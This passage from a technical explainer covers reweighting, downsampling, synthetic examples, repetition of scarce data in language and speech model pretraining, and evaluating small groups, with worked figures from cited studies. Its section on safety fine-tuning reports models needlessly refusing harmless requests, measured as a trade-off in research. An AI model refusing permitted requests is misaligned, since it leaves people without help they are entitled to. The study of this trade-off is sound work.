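In the running example, discarding 98% of the data only halves the effective sample size, from 396 to 200. The 100 scarce examples cause almost all the noise in the weighted average. Reducing the common group to 100 examples makes its half of the average equally noisy, which doubles the variance. Keeping 300 common examples and weighting the two groups equally gives an effective sample size of 300, about three quarters of the original figure.

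Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved that in some settings no method can do much better than discarding examples from the common group. Their result concerns the minimax error, which is the lowest error any method can guarantee in the worst case. In the first setting, the label defines the two groups, both groups are equally frequent in the target distribution, and the input is a number between 0 and 1. The best classifier predicts whichever label is more likely at each input. Even someone who knew the common group's distribution exactly would need the scarce group's examples to learn where each label is more likely.

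The rate at which the error falls follows from a rough calculation. Divide the inputs into K intervals, and suppose that in each one the scarce group is slightly more or slightly less likely than the common one. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the distributions change only gradually with the input, so the difference within an interval can be no larger than about 1/K. Detecting a difference that small takes about K² examples, but with s scarce examples each interval contains only about s/K. The classifier has to guess once K exceeds the cube root of s, and the guesses cost it an error of about

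1/K = s^(−1/3).

The bound does not depend on the number of common examples. A simple classifier trained on the downsampled data reaches the same rate, so in the worst case other methods can improve on it only by a constant factor. The rate is slow, since halving the bound takes eight times as many scarce examples.

The second setting has groups with different inputs but the same relation between inputs and labels. Common examples can then help wherever the two groups' inputs overlap. Chatterji and colleagues measure the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and their lower bound on the error falls with the cube root of

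scarce examples · (2 − overlap) + common examples · overlap.

They consider it unrealistic in practice to expect enough overlap for common examples to help, but how much is enough depends on the imbalance. In the running example, an overlap of just 2% makes the two terms equal, at 198 each. With 10%, the common examples contribute 990 and the scarce ones 190. At such overlaps, the theorem no longer rules out a method making good use of the common examples, though a lower bound can't guarantee that it will.

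Chatterji and colleagues also trained image networks with weighted losses and early stopping. They started with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images, and set some of these aside for validation. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy.

### Discarding on standard benchmarks

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared upsampling and downsampling with group DRO, which shifts weight towards high-loss groups. They used the three data sets described earlier and CivilComments, where a model has to recognise toxic online comments. Downsampling reduced every group to the size of the smallest. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

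| Data set | Data left after downsampling | Ordinary training | Upsampling | Downsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 3% | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 4% | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | about 19% | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Ordinary training does much better here than in the tests by Sagawa and colleagues, probably because Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The difference between upsampling and downsampling is too small to be reliable, given the variation between runs. Downsampling was much faster, though, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch against 33 for upsampling. It also depended less on regularisation. With a weak penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points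 for downsampling and 12 points for upsampling.

On MultiNLI, group DRO was clearly better than both. The groups there depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "never", which only 7% of the training pairs do. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing gives up too much to remove a pattern that affects so few examples. Discarding by label alone gave an average worst-group accuracy of 69.6%, below the 73.5% of ordinary training, perhaps because it threw away some of the few examples in the worst group.

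All these networks had already learned general features from large collections of images or text. Training on the new data mostly had to adjust how they used those features, which may be why a few hundred bird photographs were enough. A network trained from scratch would also have to learn the features from the reduced data.

Early stopping can make upsampling resemble discarding, as Idrissi and colleagues also point out. In the running example, by the time upsampling has used each scarce example three times on average, it has drawn about 300 common examples. If training stops there, about 97% of the common group is unused.

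### When weights beat discarding

Stromberg and colleagues found that weighting with their ratio from the earlier section works better than downsampling when data are limited. Their result applies to a linear classifier, such as a network's retrained last layer. Downsampling leaves fewer examples for the same number of features, so the classifier fits more of the noise. The table shows the error rate their equations give for the running example, with class centres two standard deviations apart. The rate is the same for both classes.

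| Features | Best weights | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 22.0% | 28.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 35.3% |

The choice of method hardly matters when there are only a few features, but downsampling does several percentage points worse when there are about as many features as scarce examples. This comparison holds only below 200 features, where the formula applies.

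This does not contradict the minimax theorem, which covers classifiers with no fixed form and does not determine constant factors. A factor of two in effective sample size is one such constant, and it can matter a great deal to a developer with 100 scarce examples. The benchmark results come from large networks, where weights lose their effect without regularisation. A developer who retrains a last layer with more scarce examples than features should therefore keep the common data and use weights. For a large pretrained network, downsampling takes little compute to test first, and it is the safer choice if there is no time to tune the regularisation.

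### How many examples to collect from each group

The remaining option is to collect more data, and survey statisticians have long had a rule for dividing a sample between groups. Jerzy Neyman published it in 1934. Suppose a group has target share a, its outcomes have standard deviation σ, and the survey samples m of its members. The estimated average over the target then has variance

Σ a² · σ² / m, summed over the groups.

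One more example from a group lowers this variance by about a² · σ² / m². If that reduction were larger for one group than another, moving an example from the second group to the first would lower the variance. The reduction is therefore equal for all groups at the best division, which makes m proportional to a · σ.

For the model that errs on 35% of scarce cases and 5% of common ones, the standard deviations are 0.477 and 0.218. A developer free to choose 10,000 test cases should take about 6,860 from the scarce group, because its outcomes vary more. If collecting a case costs more in one group, m should be proportional to a · σ divided by the square root of the cost. If scarce cases were four times as expensive, they would make up about 52% of the sample.

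The developer usually already has the common examples and needs to know how many scarce ones to add. The next table assumes that the developer keeps the 9,900 common examples and gives the two groups equal total weight.

| Effective sample size wanted | New scarce examples needed |
|---|---|
| 792 (twice the current value) | 102 |
| 2,000 | 427 |
| 5,500 | 1,497 |
| 10,000 | 3,245 |

Capping the weights at 10 also raised the effective sample size to 5,500, but it reduced the scarce group's share to 10%. Reaching an effective sample size of 5,500 with the full correction takes about 1,500 new scarce cases. If the developer can find them only by random sampling from the original source, where they make up 1% of cases, the developer must screen about 150,000 cases.

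### How group error falls with group size

Effective sample size measures the precision of an average, and a model's error may fall at a different rate. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's error as

A · m^(−p) + B · n^(−q) + C,

where m is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term is what only the group's own data can reduce, the second falls with data from any group, and C is an error that more data cannot remove. They trained models on many mixtures of two groups and fitted the formula to the results. The last column below shows how much the first term falls when the group doubles in size.

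| Task | Group | Exponent p | Fall in the first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air or land, from images | Animals | 0.47 | 28% |
| Malignant skin lesions | Patients aged 55 or over | 0.20 | 13% |
| Completing an online course | Students with less education | 0.14 | 9% |
| Ratings in book reviews | History books | 0.07 | 5% |

For animals the second term was nearly zero, so only more pictures of animals helped. For book reviews and online courses, the total amount of data mattered more. The fitted values are uncertain, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking them literally.

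Their model also gives a rule for dividing the training data among groups. If p is the same for all groups, the average loss on the target is lowest when m is proportional to (a · A)^(1/(p + 1)). Suppose there are two groups with equal A, p is 0.5, and one group makes up 10% of the target. That group should supply about 19% of the training data, even if the developer cares only about the overall average, because the first examples from a group reduce its error fastest.

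Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample to plan a larger collection. They took 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, fitted the formula and chose the mix that should minimise the higher of the two groups' losses. On average this beat both equal numbers and population proportions, without raising the overall loss. But for a new collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share ranged from almost zero to 82% over ten trials, depending on the pilot sample. A developer would do better to collect in stages and refit the formula than to commit the whole budget after one pilot.

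Importance weighting also helped most when a group had very little data, and its advantage shrank as the mix improved. On the book reviews, it increased the loss.

### When more data from the group makes no difference

Training on more data from a group doesn't always improve a model's performance on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on data sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

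The distance between groups in the pretrained model's internal features was a better guide to which groups would benefit than three common explanations: rarity in the earlier training data, low initial accuracy, and very unequal label frequencies. Groups with any of these traits did not consistently gain more. If two groups with the same label have similar features, training on examples from one can help the model classify the other. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this for retraining only the last layer.

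Their measure is closely related to the overlap in Chatterji and colleagues' theorem, but it uses the model's features instead of the raw inputs. Groups with very different inputs can still overlap in a good set of features, which makes the common group's data more useful than one would expect from the raw inputs. Before paying for new data, a developer can check for this overlap by testing how well a simple classifier can use the features to distinguish the groups within each label.

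### Synthetic examples

A developer who cannot collect more real cases can generate artificial ones. The best-known method, SMOTE (the synthetic minority oversampling technique), picks a scarce example, finds a similar one and places a new example at a random point on the line between them. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) describes ordinary reweighting as the simplest form of this approach, because it is equivalent to adding exact copies of scarce examples.

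A generator that uses only the 100 scarce examples and random numbers cannot add information about the group. It adds an assumption, in this case that points between two scarce examples also belong to the group. This can smooth out some of the noise if the assumption is right, but if it is wrong, the model learns something false from the new examples. Even plausible new points can have too little spread. Points placed at random between two independently chosen examples have only two thirds of the original variance. Choosing similar examples preserves more of the variance, but with many features even the most similar pair may be far apart.

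*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Zhang, 2026) separates two effects of synthetic examples. They change the weight of the scarce class, and they introduce an error wherever their distribution differs from the real one. For a well-specified model, Zhang finds no fundamental gain beyond a possible reduction in variance when data are limited, and the distribution error can add bias. For a misspecified model, the change in weight can correct mistakes in how the model ranks cases. Shimodaira found the same difference between well-specified and misspecified models for weights. In Zhang's simulations with misspecified models, adding more synthetic data did not steadily increase the gains.

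Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) give some support for the method in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*. They prove a bound on how far the average loss on SMOTE's examples can differ from the true loss on the scarce group, and derive a guarantee for kernel classifiers trained on such data. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) is more critical, as its title indicates, and proposes a test for such data.

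Synthetic examples can also hide how little data there is. If the developer adds 9,800 of them to the running example, each group has 9,900 equally weighted examples, and Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 19,800. The information about the scarce group still comes from 100 real cases, so the developer should calculate the effective sample size from those. A generator that has learned from other relevant data, such as an image model trained on many more birds, could add information. The developer would then need held-out real cases to check that the generated examples resemble the scarce group.

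## Repeating scarce data in language and speech models

Drawing a scarce group more often means using the same examples more often, and in language models this becomes a problem of its own. Developers pretrain these models (give them their first and longest training) on billions of tokens from many sources. General web text is plentiful, but text in a small language or on a specialised subject may run out after a tiny fraction of the run. The developer has to decide what share of the training budget, the total number of tokens the model will process, should go to the small source. That share determines the repetition count:

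repetition count = share × total training tokens / unique tokens in the source.

In the running example, giving the scarce group half of the draws repeats each of its examples 50 times in 10,000 draws and 100 times in 20,000. Repetition does not raise Kish's effective sample size, but up to a point it helps the model learn what the examples contain.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. In one case, they trained a model with 539 million parameters on about 54 billion tokens, all English except for a German share drawn from only 50 million unique tokens. One pass through the German text would fill 0.09% of the run. The best share they found was 1.9%, or about a billion German tokens, so the model saw each unique token about 20 times. For a model with 101 million parameters and a budget of about 10 billion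 tokens, the best share was 9.5%, or about 19 repetitions. The best shares differ by a factor of five but the repetition counts are nearly equal, so it makes sense to choose the count first and calculate the share from it.

### What more than 2,000 training runs found

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied models that repeat all of a single data set during training. Up to four passes worked almost as well as the same amount of new text, and further passes brought useful gains until about the sixteenth. Many developers adopted four as a practical limit. Sedova and colleagues asked whether the limit also applies when the model repeats only a small source and the rest of its training text is always new.

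Researchers trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce sources were German, French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia and high-quality web pages. For each source, they varied the amount of unique text and the source's share of the training mix, then measured the loss on unseen text from the same source.

The best repetition count reached 15 to 20, well above the old limit. Beyond the best count, the model overfitted and its loss on unseen text rose. The repetition count predicted when this would start, but the share alone did not, because a share that was harmless with 500 million German tokens could be too large with 50 million. Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher tolerance to the general text, which keeps giving the model something new to learn and so acts as a form of regularisation.

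The best number of repetitions rose with the training budget and fell as the amount of unique text grew. In a test with two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers, it reached about 30 for the smallest collections and stayed below 7 for the largest. The number does not have to be exact, because a wide range of values did at least as well as the best one would have done with 10% less computation.

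The same test compared ways of dividing the budget between the two sources. Dividing it in proportion to size repeats both sources equally often, while dividing it equally repeats the smaller one more. Proportional shares gave a lower average loss when the sources were small, and equal shares did when they were large. Choosing the number of repetitions separately for each source, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers, beat the best proportional mix.

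Some of the improvement in German came from training on a larger share of German and less English. The best runs increased German's share as the unique German text grew from 50 million to a billion tokens. The smallest model's average score on seven German tests rose from 37.2% to 38.6%, while its score on the English versions fell from 43.7% to 39.7%. With only 50 million German tokens, the 539-million-parameter model scored 38.8% in German, about the same as the smallest model with a billion. Several of these tests are multiple-choice and the scores are close to guessing, so small differences mean little.

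### Looser filters or more repetition

A developer can sometimes enlarge a scarce source by loosening the criteria for inclusion. Sedova and colleagues tested this with web pages that a classifier had scored for quality. The top 1% of pages contained 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the best mix with that text had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the larger band between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Early in training, up to about 5 billion tokens, the band between the 95th and 99th percentiles did best, but it was smaller and the model used it up sooner.

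The comparison puts the top 1% at a disadvantage because the smallest share tested was 10%, which repeats 26 million tokens about 115 times over the full run. A share of 1.7% would have meant about 20 repetitions and might have done much better. The result therefore shows that a looser filter beats very heavy repetition, but not that it beats a reasonable amount of repetition.

Further tests support this reading. With five times as much text in every band, giving the top 1% a 10% share meant repeating it about 23 times, and the bands' best losses were close. With ten times as much, the band between the 95th and 99th percentiles had the lowest loss throughout. When all the sets were about the same size, and so were repeated about equally often, the strictest filter always gave the lowest loss.

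### The falling value of repeated text

To predict the best share without trying them all, Sedova and colleagues used a formula from Muennighoff's team for the value of repeated text. With U unique tokens and a repetition count of r, the scarce source is worth

U · [1 + k · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))]

unique tokens. The constant k, which they estimate from training runs, sets how quickly repeated text loses value. When r is small, each pass counts almost fully. When r is large, the total approaches U · (1 + k) and further passes add nearly nothing. The next table uses 50 million unique tokens and an illustrative k of 15.

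| Repetition count | Tokens processed | Equivalent unique tokens | Value of one more token, compared with a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 50 million | 100% |
| 4 | 200 million | 186 million | 82% |
| 20 | 1 billion | 589 million | 28% |
| 40 | 2 billion | 744 million | 7% |
| No limit | No limit | 800 million | 0% |

The effective data for the whole run are the general tokens plus v times this figure, where v is the number of general tokens that one new token from the scarce source is worth. The predicted loss on the scarce source is then

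E + A / (effective data)^a + g · share.

E is the loss that more data cannot remove, and the last term directly penalizes the scarce source's share. Sedova and colleagues fit all the constants to their results.

The best count follows from comparing two uses of the same token of budget. A new general token adds 1 to the effective data, and another repeated token adds v · e^(−(r − 1)/k). The two are equal at

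r = 1 + k · log v.

If k is 15 and a German token is worth 3.5 English ones, this gives about 20 repetitions. The penalty on the share lowers the best number somewhat.

Sedova and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of training and tested it on the second half. Following its recommended share typically wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share, while following a formula that counted repeated text as new wasted 88%. Predictions for a larger model than any used in the fitting were less reliable, with 24% wasted for mathematics, 58% for German and at least 94% for French and Swahili. The researchers attribute the French and Swahili results to the narrow range of shares they had tested at that size.

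The formula also can't reproduce overfitting during a run. At a fixed share, longer training always increases the effective data, so the predicted loss never rises, although the measured loss sometimes did. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a newer formula by Justin Lovelace and co-authors that adds a penalty for overfitting and predicts the loss more accurately.

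### Which subjects tolerate repetition

Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance (a different team from the one behind Cooldown) studied how the best number of repetitions depends on the subject. They mixed general web text with specialised text from mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medicine, using one of these sources at a time. The unique specialised text amounted to 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training budget, and they trained on it between one and seven times. When it was 5% of the budget and was used five times, specialised text made up a quarter of the training run.

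| Source | Best repetition count |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medical text | 3 to 4 |

For each combination of source, model size and amount of unique text, they fitted a curve to the losses and took its lowest point as the best number of repetitions. This number had a correlation of −0.944 with the lowest loss the model reached on the source, so it tended to be higher for text that the models could predict well. Its correlation was 0.400 with model size and only 0.018 with the fraction of unique text.

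The figure of −0.944 is less precise than it looks because it rests on many training runs but only four sources, which could differ in other ways that affect repetition. A developer can use the loss on a small pilot model to choose which repetition counts to try, but should still try several.

Li and colleagues also held each source's total share constant, so that more repetition meant less unique text. The old limit of four passes came from this kind of comparison. For mathematics, four passes through a quarter of the text were almost as good as one pass through all of it. For Wikipedia, two passes did little harm, but the loss rose sharply after that. Repeating the mathematics text hardly changed the loss on news and scientific papers from outside the source.

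### Learning facts and fitting noise

To explain these results, Li and colleagues analysed a simple linear model that learns many separate facts, some common and some rare, from observations with random noise. They split the model's error into three parts. The first comes from facts that the model is too small to represent, and repetition cannot change it. The second comes from facts that the model has not yet fully learned, and it shrinks with every pass. The third comes from fitting the noise, and it grows with every pass.

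A case with one fact shows the trade-off. Suppose the true value is 1, the model starts at 0, and the training data contain a single noisy observation. Each pass moves the model a tenth of the remaining distance towards that observation. After r passes, the expected squared error is

0.9^(2r) + σ² · (1 − 0.9^r)²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The left-hand term is what the model has yet to learn, and the right-hand term is the noise it has fitted.

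| Passes | Not yet learned | Noise fitted, σ² = 1 | Total, σ² = 1 | Total, σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

The best number of passes is 7 with the noisier observation and 15 with the cleaner one. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, less noise never lowers the best number of passes. They use this to explain why sources with a low loss can be repeated more, assuming that a low loss indicates little noise.

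After many passes, the noise term would approach σ²/m with m independent observations of the fact, but it approaches σ² with m copies of one observation. However, the theory covers a model that repeats its entire training set, so it leaves out the general text that makes repetition less harmful in a mixture.

### Whether larger models tolerate more repetition

Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfit after fewer repetitions, although they still reached a lower loss on the scarce source. Li and colleagues found that larger models tolerate slightly more repetition. The results differ mainly because the comparisons hold different things constant.

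Sedova and colleagues compare models that have processed the same number of tokens. After 10 billion tokens, the 101-million-parameter model has seen about 100 tokens per parameter and the 539-million-parameter model about 19. The larger model has more capacity to memorise repeated text. Li and colleagues instead increase the token budget in proportion to model size, as developers commonly do. When they kept the budget fixed, they also found that the best number of repetitions fell towards one as models grew.

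The German results fit this explanation. Both models in the opening example trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, and their best counts were 19 and 20. The highest count tested for the larger model was also about 20, so its true optimum may be higher.

But Li and colleagues set the amount of unique specialised text as a fraction of the budget, so larger models also got more of it. A developer with a fixed collection cannot add unique text as the model grows. Varying the fraction from 2.5% to 10% made little difference, but the 50 million German tokens were only 0.09% of the larger model's budget, far below that range. This gap may also partly explain why the two studies recommend such different numbers of repetitions. When the unique text fills 10% of the budget, seven repetitions take up 70% of the run and displace most of the general text, while 20 repetitions of the German text took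 up only 1.9%.

Li and colleagues recommend finding the best number of repetitions on a small model with the same number of tokens per parameter, then using it as a cautious estimate for the large model. If the scarce source is very small, the developer should probably shrink it for the small run too, so that it fills the same fraction of the training budget in both.

The pilot should also copy the learning-rate schedule. Both studies kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in their main experiments, but many developers lower it towards the end of training. Li and colleagues found that the earlier this reduction began, the fewer repetitions the model tolerated, possibly because small steps let it fit repeated examples more closely. The repetition counts from either study may therefore be too high for runs that lower the learning rate. The same effect would also favour repeating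 scarce data mostly early in training, as Cooldown does.

### Sharing a speech model among 1,600 languages

With many scarce groups, the developer usually sets one rule for all of them instead of a repetition count for each. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Omnilingual ASR* for Meta's speech-recognition system, which covers more than 1,600 languages. Within each collection of recordings, they used temperature sampling, with the setting given as a power equal to one divided by the temperature. A power of 1 keeps the original mix, and a power of 0 draws all languages equally often. They used a second power in the same way to balance the collections.

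If one language has 99 times as much data as another, sampling each language in proportion to its amount of data raised to the power 0.25 reduces the ratio to about 3. Training then uses each hour of the rare language about 31 times as often as an hour of the common one.

They tried seven settings on a billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of characters the model got wrong under three of them. The moderate setting used powers of 0.5 for collections and 0.25 for languages.

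| Test data | Original mix | Moderate | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages with under 10 hours | 26.40 | 23.09 | 21.14 |
| Languages with 10 to 50 hours | 8.09 | 7.86 | 6.12 |
| Languages with over 50 hours | 6.75 | 6.54 | 6.28 |
| MMS-lab (over 1,000 languages) | 6.09 | 6.05 | 4.47 |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 3.20 | 3.32 | 3.86 |
| Common Voice | 21.30 | 16.42 | 17.73 |
| Babel | 28.72 | 25.41 | 27.55 |

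Uniform sampling was best for the rare languages and even for the common ones. Its harm to common languages appears only when the results are broken down by collection. On Multilingual LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobooks in widely spoken languages, uniform sampling led to about a fifth more errors than the original mix. On Common Voice and Babel, which have noisier recordings and more varied speakers, it beat the original mix but did worse than the moderate setting.

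This does not show in the averages by language because MMS-lab contains most of the languages. Its recordings are mainly religious readings and cover a narrow range of speaking conditions. A model trained on MMS-lab alone got 6.34% of characters wrong on Multilingual LibriSpeech, compared with 3.27% for a model trained on all the collections. Keren and colleagues therefore chose the moderate setting for the final system, accepting some loss of accuracy on rare languages for better performance across recording conditions.

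They also adapted separate copies of the system to 11 languages with 5 to 10 hours of recordings each. For the smallest model, 5,000 further training steps reduced the error rate from 10.4% to 2.9% for Upper Sorbian and from 19.7% to 9.9% for Luxembourgish. The shared model stays unchanged, so performance on the common languages doesn't suffer, but someone has to maintain a separate model for each language.

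New recordings can help even more. For 13 languages that the other collections already covered, adding the project's new recordings to the training data lowered the average error rate from 39.5% to 11.5%. Keren and colleagues tested on recordings from the same new collections, so part of the gain comes from learning the more natural and often noisier speech in those collections.

### How large a share safety examples should have

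Developers face a similar choice when they fine-tune a language model to refuse harmful requests. Such refusals are usually rare in fine-tuning data. The model may answer harmful requests if it is trained on too few refusals, and may refuse harmless ones if it is trained on too many.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning on safety examples alone. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the rate of harmful answers on one test fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. But the refusal rate rose from 20–22% to 74–84% for harmless requests written to resemble attacks, and from 4.5% to 32–36% for ordinary harmless requests.

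Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, directly varied the share of refusals in the training data of a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. They held fixed 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests, and changed the amount of general data. The shares of refusals in the table follow from these counts.

| General data | Refusals in the training mix | Harmful requests refused, of 16 | Harmless requests refused, of 34 |
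|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

Raising the general data from 10% to 40% prevented eight of the 11 needless refusals but led to one more harmful answer. Between 40% and 60%, the results differ by only one or two answers, and Menezes and colleagues trained only one model at each setting, so the best share within that range is uncertain. In a larger test, their final model, trained with 48% general data, refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

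The type of harmless data also matters. An earlier version with about the same share of general data still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in a crisis. Menezes and colleagues reduced these refusals by adding more examples of such requests with helpful answers. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested 15 combinations of safety examples and examples meant to prevent needless refusals, and found the best balance with 1,200 of each.

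Refusals were not scarce in any of these mixes. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a case where they were scarce, with one safety example for every 100 examples of an ordinary task. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, on seven tasks. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for which this ratio gives only about 72 safety examples. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers, by the public collection the safety examples came from and the method used to choose them.

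| Safety examples added | After GSM8K | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 20.2% |
| BeaverTails, random | 67.7% | 59.2% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 18.7% | 13.7% |
| Aegis, random | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Aegis, selected | 0.9% | 4.3% |

About 72 examples were enough to more than double the rate of harmful answers or to cut it by five sixths. Zhang and colleagues suspect that BeaverTails contains many noisy examples. Their method selects the requests on which the model most needs correcting. It compares the model's internal response to a reference answer with its internal response to its own answer, and keeps the examples in which the reference answer produces a much stronger refusal signal.

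Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in the GSM8K runs. A larger share of BeaverTails examples made the model less safe. A few Aegis examples achieved most of the improvement in safety, but adding more sometimes increased harmful answers again, perhaps because the model overfitted to the risks those examples covered. Safer models generally also refused more harmless requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise reports that each increase in safety examples brought a smaller gain in safety than the last and more needless refusals.

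## Checking whether reweighting helped

A group that is scarce in the training data is usually scarce in the test data too, because developers tend to draw both from the same source. So the shortage of examples that makes training noisy also makes it hard to tell whether the weights helped.

### How precisely a small test set measures accuracy

An accuracy a, measured on n independent cases, has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). With 100 test cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±8 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 6,100 cases.

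Published comparisons often rest on few cases. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* reports that a random forest identified 84.6% of the patients who died and another model, XGBoost, identified 76.9%. The test set contained only 13 deaths, so the random forest identified 11 and XGBoost 10. The 95% confidence interval for 11 out of 13 runs from 55% to 98%.

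Testing both models on the same cases helps because the difference in accuracy then depends only on the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose weighting raises accuracy on 100 scarce cases from 80% to 86%. If it corrected six errors and introduced none, two equally accurate models would show a split that uneven by chance only 3% of the time. If it corrected ten and introduced four, they would do so 18% of the time. The developer should therefore report the number of errors corrected and the number introduced, as well as the two accuracies.

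### The worst of several groups and the best of many settings

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy measurements, so it tends to come from a group that scored low by chance, which makes it too low. The best score among many settings tends to be too high for the same reason. The table shows what to expect when every true accuracy is 80% and each measurement uses a separate set of 100 cases.

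| Number of measurements | Average of the lowest | Average of the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 82% |
| 4 | 76% | 84% |
| 16 | 73% | 87% |
| 50 | 71% | 89% |

The downward bias nearly disappears when one group is far worse than the rest, because that group almost always has the lowest measured accuracy. Weighting can therefore look less useful than it is if it brings the groups closer together, since the bias then lowers the weighted model's score more. Suppose an unweighted model has true accuracies of 95% in three groups and 70% in the fourth, and weighting brings all four to 80%. The true worst-group accuracy rises by 10 points, but with 100 test cases per group the measured gain averages only about 6. To avoid the bias, the developer can find the worst group on one half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. Estimates from half the data are noisier, so reporting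 every group's accuracy with its interval also helps.

The upward bias matters when a developer tries many weights, penalties and stopping times on a small validation set. Models trained with different settings usually make many of the same errors, which reduces the bias. Suppose 50 models are equally good, and for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on only 8% of cases. The winner's measured accuracy is then about 4.5 points too high instead of 9. The winner may still be a sensible choice, but a fair estimate of its accuracy requires test data that played no part in choosing it.

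The unweighted model also needs the same amount of tuning as the reweighted one, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of tuning. Holstege and colleagues instead chose the regularisation settings for the standard weights and reused them for their tuned weights, which may have put their own method at a disadvantage. Their gains shrank when the validation set became very small. Cross-validation makes better use of few examples, because each scarce example is used for validation once and for training in the other rounds.

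### A comparison with unweighted training

For the running example, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Train models with weight ratios of 1 (no weights), 10, 33 and 99, using the same data splits and the same five or more random seeds for each ratio. Compare the models within each seed.
2. Draw 100 scarce and 9,900 common examples with replacement from the training data, and retrain at each ratio. Repeat this about 20 times, and record how much the predictions for a fixed set of held-out scarce cases vary.
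3. Plot each group's held-out error, and the variation from step 2, against the weight ratio.

Running several seeds shows how much the result depends on the starting point and the order of the batches. Adding more seeds does not reduce the noise from having only 100 test cases, because every run uses the same ones. It also does not show what would have happened with a different set of 100 scarce training examples, which the resampling in step 2 is meant to estimate.

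As an example of what to look for, the table gives the expected squared errors of the linear model with 100 features and two intercepts, excluding noise in the outcomes, for a wide and a narrow gap between the groups. The second column shows how much a prediction typically changes from one training sample to another.

| Weight ratio | Movement of predictions | Scarce-group error, gap of 1 | Common-group error, gap of 1 | Scarce-group error, gap of 0.1 |
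|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.025 |
| 33 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.074 |
| 99 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.258 |

With the wide gap, the predictions become less stable as the weights grow, but the scarce group's error still falls because weighting removes more error from bias than it adds from noise. With the narrow gap, the predictions become unstable in exactly the same way, but the scarce group's error rises from the start because there was almost no bias to remove and the weights mainly amplify noise. Unstable predictions alone therefore do not show that weighting has failed.

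The developer can also estimate the changes in squared bias and variance separately. The squared error on held-out cases is the sum of the outcome noise, the squared bias and the variance. Subtracting the variance estimated by resampling leaves the outcome noise and the squared bias. The outcome noise is the same at every weight ratio, so any fall in the remainder is a fall in squared bias. With the wide gap, the remainder falls by 0.73 between no weights and full weights, while the variance rises by 0.24.

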